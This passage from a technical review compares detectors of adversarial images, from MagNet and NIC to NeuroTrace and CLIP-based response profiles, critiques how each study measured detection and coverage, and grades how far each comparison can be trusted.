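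| MagNet | Autoencoder error | None | 99% | 10% | 24% | 0.4% |
| DNR | Classifiers on hidden layers | None | 90% | 27% | 46% | 4% |
| SFAD | Similar, with a reject option | None | 89% | 52% | 93% | 11% |
| NIC | Model of normal activity in each layer | None | 90% | 79% | 58% | 44% |

NIC performed best against white-box attacks and SFAD against black-box attacks. The ranking also changed between datasets. Feature squeezing was second against white-box attacks on handwritten digits but sixth on CIFAR-10.

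These averages don't support an overall ranking because coverage varied so much between detectors. MagNet refused fewer than 1% of normal images and NIC about 10%, so some of NIC's lead may come from its lower coverage. Against one attack, LID had a detection rate of 0% and coverage of 100%, which means it flagged nothing. With a different threshold, it might have caught some of these attacks. Plotting detection rate against coverage for each detector, or comparing them all at the same coverage, would have avoided the problem.

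Density with uncertainty and LID also had the advantage of being trained on the attack used to test them. For one version of BIM, they detected 99.6% and 98.6% of adversarial images. When Aldahdooh and colleagues used the same attack on a substitute network and transferred the images to the target network, these rates fell to 0.2% and 1.3%. The detectors had apparently learned to recognize only BIM images made on the target network.

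On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, NIC detected 100% of the images from every attack at 90% coverage, while most other detectors did worse than on the simpler datasets. NIC's perfect result is suspicious because an accidental difference in how the software processed normal and adversarial images could also produce it. The survey also isn't fully independent, because three of its four authors had helped develop NSS.

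*MEAD* (2022) addressed the problem of averages by testing detectors against several attacks at once, without specifying which attacks were used. The leading detectors mostly failed, and did much worse than in tests with one attack at a time. This was true of detectors trained on attacks and of those trained only on normal inputs.

The last column of the survey table suggests why. If several attacks all succeed on the same originals, the share of originals on which a detector catches every version can't be higher than its detection rate for the attack it detects least often. On CIFAR-10, that share would be at most 11% for every detector except NIC. MEAD still assumes attackers who don't know the detector, so even its results may be too favourable.

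### NeuroTrace and unseen attacks

Two papers from 2026 separate attacks used in the detector's training from other attacks. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) represents a network's processing of an input as a graph. The nodes are neurons or groups of neurons whose activation is strong enough, and the edges carry the weights that connect them. A second neural network learns to classify these graphs as normal or adversarial.

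These are the detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a reported 99% coverage:

| Attack | Trained on this attack | Trained on all six attacks | Trained on the other group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (white-box) | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD (white-box) | 90.5% | 100% | 97% |
| APGD (white-box) | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Square (black-box) | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| SPSA (black-box) | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| SIA (black-box) | 99% | 100% | 100% |

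For the last column, the researchers trained the detector on white-box attacks and tested it on black-box ones, or the reverse. The detector seems to catch all three white-box attacks more often when it was not trained on them. But the published rates for this test are consistent with a test set of only 30 normal and 30 adversarial inputs. With 30 normal inputs, the smallest measurable false positive rate above zero is 3.3%, which is too coarse to measure 99% coverage. A detector that flags none of the 30 could still have an underlying false positive rate of almost 10%.

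The attacks also changed each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, almost ten times the common limit of 8/255. Such large changes are probably easier to detect.

NeuroTrace was compared only with CIGA, which builds similar graphs. NeuroTrace had the higher detection rate on all six attacks, by 9.7 percentage points on PGD. Its figures for the three white-box attacks match the accuracy of the version trained on all six attacks, so it was probably trained on the attacks used in the test, whereas CIGA is trained only on normal inputs. The comparison also doesn't give the coverage of either detector.

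Ben Hmida and Khan acknowledge that a detector's performance after training on every attack is weak evidence of how it would perform on unseen ones, and that they didn't test against attackers who know the detector. They measured 16 to 21 seconds to build each CIFAR-10 graph, which is too slow to screen inputs for most live services. They suggest using the method to investigate incidents afterwards.

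### Response profiles and unseen attacks

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) provides a more informative test. Its detector protects CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector compares each image with 70 general phrases about things such as animals, vehicles and food, then reduces the results to 43 numbers. These include the average match in each category and how much the matches change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network learns to tell normal from adversarial images using these numbers.

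Detectors trained separately for each attack, and tested on that same attack, had an average AUC of 0.985. Detectors trained only on PGD had an average AUC of 0.948 on attacks they had not seen in training. Both averages are over the same 36 combinations of four attacks other than PGD, three datasets and three versions of CLIP.

This drop matters at high coverage, even though it looks small. If the scores follow normal distributions of equal width, these AUCs correspond to detection rates of about 92% and 74% at 95% coverage, so the detector misses roughly three times as many attacks. The assumption fits the one test where the paper gives both measures. The AUC there was 0.987, which would correspond to a detection rate of 93%, and the reported rate was 92.9%.

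Some of the four unseen attacks were newer to the detector than others. MI-FGSM is closely related to PGD, and AutoAttack includes versions of PGD. The flow attack is a better test of whether the detector generalises, because it bends the image instead of changing each pixel's brightness directly. On this attack, the average AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.928.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also test a detector that uses only the highest class probability and needs no training on attacks. They compare it with the version of their own detector trained on each attack, which gives theirs an advantage. When neither detector has been trained on the attack, the simple one has the higher AUC in 10 of the 36 combinations, including 8 of the 12 on Tiny ImageNet. On STL-10, another set of photographs, their detector has the higher AUC in all 12 combinations, often by more than 0.20.

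The comparison of the new detector with four distance-based scores, including LID and the Mahalanobis distance, is more careful. All the detectors used the same image model, data splits and sample sizes, and each was tested against its own detector-aware attack. On CIFAR-10, the new detector had an average AUC of 0.793, compared with 0.693 for the best distance score. On STL-10, the figures were 0.838 and 0.752.

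The Mahalanobis score averaged 0.693 on CIFAR-10 under these attacks, while a simplified version of it had an AUC below 0.01 under the detector-aware attack in the same researchers' earlier work on the verifier. The models differ, but the gap is so large that the newer attacks may have been much weaker.

### Grading the comparisons

These grades apply to attackers who don't know the detector, unless otherwise noted in the table. The 16-detector test by Lorenz and colleagues is included because it meets more of the conditions than the other neural network comparisons here.

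| Comparison | Trust | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OC-score and ambiguity, KU Leuven | High | Same inputs and attacks, no tuning needed, large differences that depend on the kind of attack |
| OC-score and outlier detectors, XGBoost and random forests | High | Default settings are unlikely to explain such large gaps |
| OC-score and LOF, GROOT | Moderate | Some gaps are small enough for tuning to reverse |
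| OC-score and ML-LOO | Moderate | The simplified version of ML-LOO sometimes ranks inputs backwards |
| OC-score and Iceman | Low as a ranking | Iceman probably knew the attack budget |
| 16 detectors, Lorenz and colleagues | Fairly high | Equal coverage, common attacks and separate results for each attack |
| Eight detectors, Aldahdooh and colleagues | Low as a ranking | Unequal coverage and unequal knowledge of attacks |
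| One attack and several at once, MEAD | Moderate | The drop fits the survey's worst-attack results, but the attackers don't know the detector |
| NeuroTrace and CIGA | Low | Only NeuroTrace had seen attacks in training |
| Response profiles and confidence | Moderate | Many combinations, but the winner changes with the dataset |
| Response profiles and distance scores, detector-aware attacks | Low to moderate | Well-matched set-up, but possibly weak attacks |

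An experiment can still be useful when its ranking of detectors gets a low grade. The Iceman paper is the only outside test of the OC-score in the table, and the OC-score's two failures there give operators good reason to try it on their own data before relying on it. They could do this with a few hundred attacks on the deployed ensemble and normal inputs that weren't used to build the reference set.
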